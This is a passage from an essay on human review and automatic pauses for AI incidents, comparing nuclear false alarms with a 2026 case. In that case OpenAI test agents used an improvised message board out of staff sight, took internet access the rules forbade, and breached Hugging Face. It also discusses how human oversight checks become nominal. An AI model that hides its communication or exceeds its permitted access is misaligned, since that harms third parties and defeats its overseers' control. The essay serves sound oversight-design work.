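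Now suppose one false alarm in five comes from a fault that produces both signals. The chance of a real incident when both appear is then only 9%, so the system should wait for the reviewer even if the review takes twelve minutes. A designer who assumed the signals were independent would choose the wrong policy.

The designer should require two independent signals before any drastic act, such as deleting a model, cutting off a service that other people depend on, or shutting down the AI systems that are defending a network. The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 are good evidence for comparing a computer's conclusions with the sensor data behind them. They are weaker evidence for relying on two kinds of sensor, because the sensors were working properly.

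A network record that the agents cannot edit and a report from another company are more independent of each other than two copies of a model reading the same log, which provide little more evidence than one copy. OpenAI concluded from the breach that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, because agents can search for gaps very quickly.

However, requiring a second signal before a reversible pause that causes little disruption would be a mistake, because it would delay the only step that gives people time to look for that signal.

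### Keep test data off live channels

Of these steps, separating tests from live warnings probably has the best nuclear evidence, because test data passed as real in November 1979 and twice more the following March. NORAD then built a test facility that Hart and Goldwater describe as electrically and physically separate from the command post. But investigators never established how the test data reached the screens in November, so they could not be sure which change would have prevented it.

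With AI, the opposite confusion can occur because a test can reach live systems, as the ExploitGym runs did. Staff who know a test is running may also dismiss a real alarm as part of it, which seems to be roughly what happened on 27 June. Simulated alarms therefore need their own channel, or at least a label that the agents under test cannot write or change, since agents could otherwise label their own activity as a drill.

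### Give the reviewer a way to distrust the display

On 3 June 1980, the officers had good reason to think their screens were wrong, but their procedures provided only for attack conferences. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig suggests that it might have helped to have a checklist option such as "I don't trust this thing and have no idea why it behaves like this."

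The option to report a doubtful display needs to have a definite effect. Choosing it might keep any reversible steps in place, show the reviewer the raw data, and call in the people who maintain the monitoring system. The reviewer could then use it without first deciding whether the incident was real. Otherwise a doubtful reviewer may just pass the alarm upwards, as the Pentagon duty officer did that night.

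Podvig drew this idea from a single pair of alarms, and apparently nobody has tested it. Sharon Weiner's survey experiment gives it some indirect support, because more people chose not to launch when the list of options included not launching. Reviewers may use the new option to avoid hard decisions. If they use it often, the designer should find out whether the display or the training is at fault.

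### Rehearse with false alarms

Blair practised launching on warning roughly a hundred times as a young officer. Drills that always end the same way teach people to expect that ending, so drills for an AI incident should mix simulated incidents and false alarms in an order the reviewers don't know. The organisers should count both missed incidents and unnecessary stops, because a reviewer who stopped everything would get a perfect score if only misses counted.

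NORAD gave its formal answer much faster on 6 June 1980 than it had three days earlier. Practice may have helped, but the same fault caused both alarms, so the faster answer is weak evidence of how people would handle a new fault.

Drills conflict with the earlier advice to keep test data off live channels, because a realistic false alarm is test data. Most drills can avoid this by using a replica of the reviewer's screen. When a company wants to test the real telephones and the people who answer them, one named person outside the review should know the alarm is a drill and be able to end it.

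A few drills can reveal problems such as a wrong telephone number, but they are too few to measure how often reviewers make mistakes. By the method applied earlier to NORAD's conferences, a team would need 29 consecutive drills without an error to be 95% confident that its error rate was below 10%. At one drill a year, that would take 29 years.

The drill should include stopping the system as well as deciding whether to stop it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, advises companies to document who can disable each important system, how long this takes and what else would break. It recommends a discussion exercise, then a live drill where feasible.

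### Record every alarm

NORAD lacked records of false computer messages before June 1980, which is an obvious warning. But records alone probably would not have prevented that month's alarms, since NORAD was already investigating the first false readings when the chip failed again.

With a shared record, OpenAI staff might have connected several separate observations before the agents reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May 2026, one team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. On-call staff came across the board on 27 June. In early July, after agents had knocked the package store offline, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or understand its significance.

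A useful entry gives the time of the first sign, the time a person saw it, the evidence that person had, the decision, and what turned out to be true. The record should include dismissed alarms, because nobody can estimate p without them. It will also show whether a twelve-minute review actually takes that long.

Companies may have reasons to keep less detailed records. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company lacked proper safeguards and monitoring. A detailed record of dismissed alarms could be damaging evidence in such a case. According to Bureau of AI, a revised federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would add civil penalties for near misses. If the penalties apply to having a near miss, and not just to hiding one, they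 will discourage companies from looking for near misses.

### Objections

Critics of human checks can argue that people add delay without adding accuracy. OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June and the Patriot crews of 2003 each had the time or authority to stop a mistake and did not, which supports that argument.

The earlier figures let us calculate how much a reviewer saves. Suppose one alarm in 40 is real. Pausing automatically on all 40 would cause 39 needless pauses, costing $1.17 million. Reviewing every alarm first would avoid those pauses but allow $240,000 of harm from the real incident, for a saving of $930,000. But if the reviewer wrongly dismisses half of real incidents, and each dismissed incident does $2 million of harm, the expected harm rises to $1.12 million and the saving falls to $50,000, probably less than the reviewer's salary.

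The objection is right about some reviewers, and drills can show which ones. It is weaker when the system pauses first and a person decides whether to restart it, because a slow decision then prolongs the pause rather than the harm. It hardly applies when a person must approve an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, because waiting usually does little harm. The remaining danger is that someone wrongly restarts a paused system, as OpenAI did when it resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

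People may also stop paying attention if alarms are frequent, as Harold Brown feared in 1980. The nuclear record does not show whether frequent false alarms would have led officers to miss a real attack, because no attack occurred.

At an AI company, the number of alarms may become a problem before reviewers' boredom does. A reviewer who spends twelve minutes on each alarm can handle 40 in an eight-hour shift without a break. If 200 arrive, each gets less than two and a half minutes. The company then has to hire more people, raise the threshold for an alarm, or let software discard most of them, as Hugging Face does with its security signals. If software discards most alarms, it becomes the main check, and someone should regularly examine a sample of what it discards. Drills can also keep a few realistic incidents among the alarms, so that reviewers find one more than once in a career.

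A harder problem is that someone might set off automatic stops on purpose. If each pause costs $30,000, an attacker who could trigger ten a day would cost the company $300,000 daily without breaking into anything. Past records of accidental false alarms would also become a poor guide to p, because the attacker would be choosing when alarms occur.

Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry about a real attack that began with stray data, and Podvig compares their scenario to what people would now call a cyberattack. The senators offered no answer, and no known Cold War case provides one.

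The system can pause only the agent or credential involved, so that each false trigger does less damage. A longer or wider stop can require a second signal that the same attacker would find difficult to forge. The company can also limit the number of automatic pauses, but an attacker might use up the limit and then begin the real attack. When the limit is reached, the company should therefore keep the alarms on and assign more people to respond to them.

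### Signs that a check is nominal

A check can satisfy a rule requiring human approval and still have almost no effect. Most signs of an ineffective check are easy to test for.

| Sign | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer approves nearly everything | Plant some requests that deserve a refusal |
| Decisions take less time than reading the evidence | Compare the two times |
| The reviewer sees only a summary from the system under review | Ask to see the raw record of one case |
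| The reviewer cannot stop anything without permission | Ask for a stop during a drill |
| Silence counts as approval | Leave an alert unanswered |
| A refusal takes much more work than an approval | Try both |

A high approval rate is suspicious but does not prove much by itself. If 10 requests out of 1,000 are bad, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% and one who never looks will approve 100%. The organisers can distinguish the two much more clearly by planting, say, 20 bad requests, because a careful reviewer should refuse nearly all of them.

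The results of the time test are harder to dismiss. A log of 1,500 words takes about six minutes to read at an ordinary pace. If the typical approval comes after 20 seconds, reviewers are usually approving without reading the full log, perhaps relying on the summary at the top or the system's good reputation.

A human check may also catch some kinds of mistakes but not others. The officer who verifies the president's code before a nuclear launch, for example, checks only who is giving the order. In an AI company, a person who confirms that an agent has permission to delete a database may similarly not be checking whether the deletion is a mistake. Anyone evaluating a check should ask what kinds of mistakes the reviewer could catch.

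### Published plans for AI emergencies

Governments have done more to make companies report AI incidents than to prepare for stopping them. The Future Society's *ai security policy* notes that California, New York and the EU all require reports, but that the United States has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

China's National Emergency Response Plan had already listed AI security in February 2025. According to The Strategist, an Australian policy site, this made China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China can build on the emergency management system it has had since the early 2000s. Listing a hazard in a national plan makes someone responsible for it, but does not show how quickly they could act.

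Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October that the government would set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Narayan said the country had to prepare for agents that behave unexpectedly or go beyond their instructions, and could not rely solely on the companies to manage the risk.

American proposals focus on the power to shut down AI systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In November, a panel of experts recommended a similar power for California. Newsweek reports that it would involve several layers of intervention rather than a single switch, and that companies would have to report most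 safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The next day, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced a federal proposal that includes an emergency power to stop dangerous models (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Bureau of AI objects that the summaries of the two November proposals do not specify what evidence would count as an emergency, so an official would have to decide this under pressure. This is a fair criticism of plans at such an early stage. The pause rule suggests that they need estimates of the harm from waiting and the harm from a mistaken shutdown, and a standard for how sure the official must be. A government order also means more people to reach and persuade. It might have been useful in the two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but it would not help with an incident that lasts 29 minutes.

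OpenAI's plan is more specific than any of these. Under its 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, described earlier, the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to continue. The company also intends to define which behaviour triggers which response, and who can pause work, isolate systems, notify other companies and approve a restart. Much of this was still in development when OpenAI published the plan.

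The 30 minutes may be too long for some incidents. If the alert takes another 30 minutes to reach the staff, a faulty agent doing $20,000 of harm a minute would do $1.2 million of harm before the pause. If a pause costs $30,000, pausing automatically would be better for any alarm with more than a 2.4% chance of being real. OpenAI's planned automatic stop would act only if nobody responded, so it would not trigger if staff answered promptly and then spent half an hour investigating.

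Other companies have published less. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that AI companies were planning for the aftermath of a disaster, including public anger, which is a different task from stopping one. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, finds that many businesses that only use AI have tested plans for cyberattacks, but few have updated them for AI incidents. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer, recommends starting with the Coalition for Secure AI's response framework.

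Research institutes have worked mostly on the case in which people lose control of an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for emergency protocols because a failure could spread through essential services. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) concentrates on the warning signs of such an event.

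*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes preparing abilities that would be useful in many crises instead of trying to predict which one will happen. This seems sensible for a human check too, since a well-tested way to stop an agent is useful whether the incident comes from a bad instruction, a stolen credential or something nobody has thought of.

Countries' readiness is still hard to compare. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses their ability to respond to AI incidents partly by whether they have an emergency plan that covers AI, have arrangements for coordinating agencies, have held exercises since 2024 and have experience with real incidents. A country could meet all four criteria without anyone having timed a shutdown.
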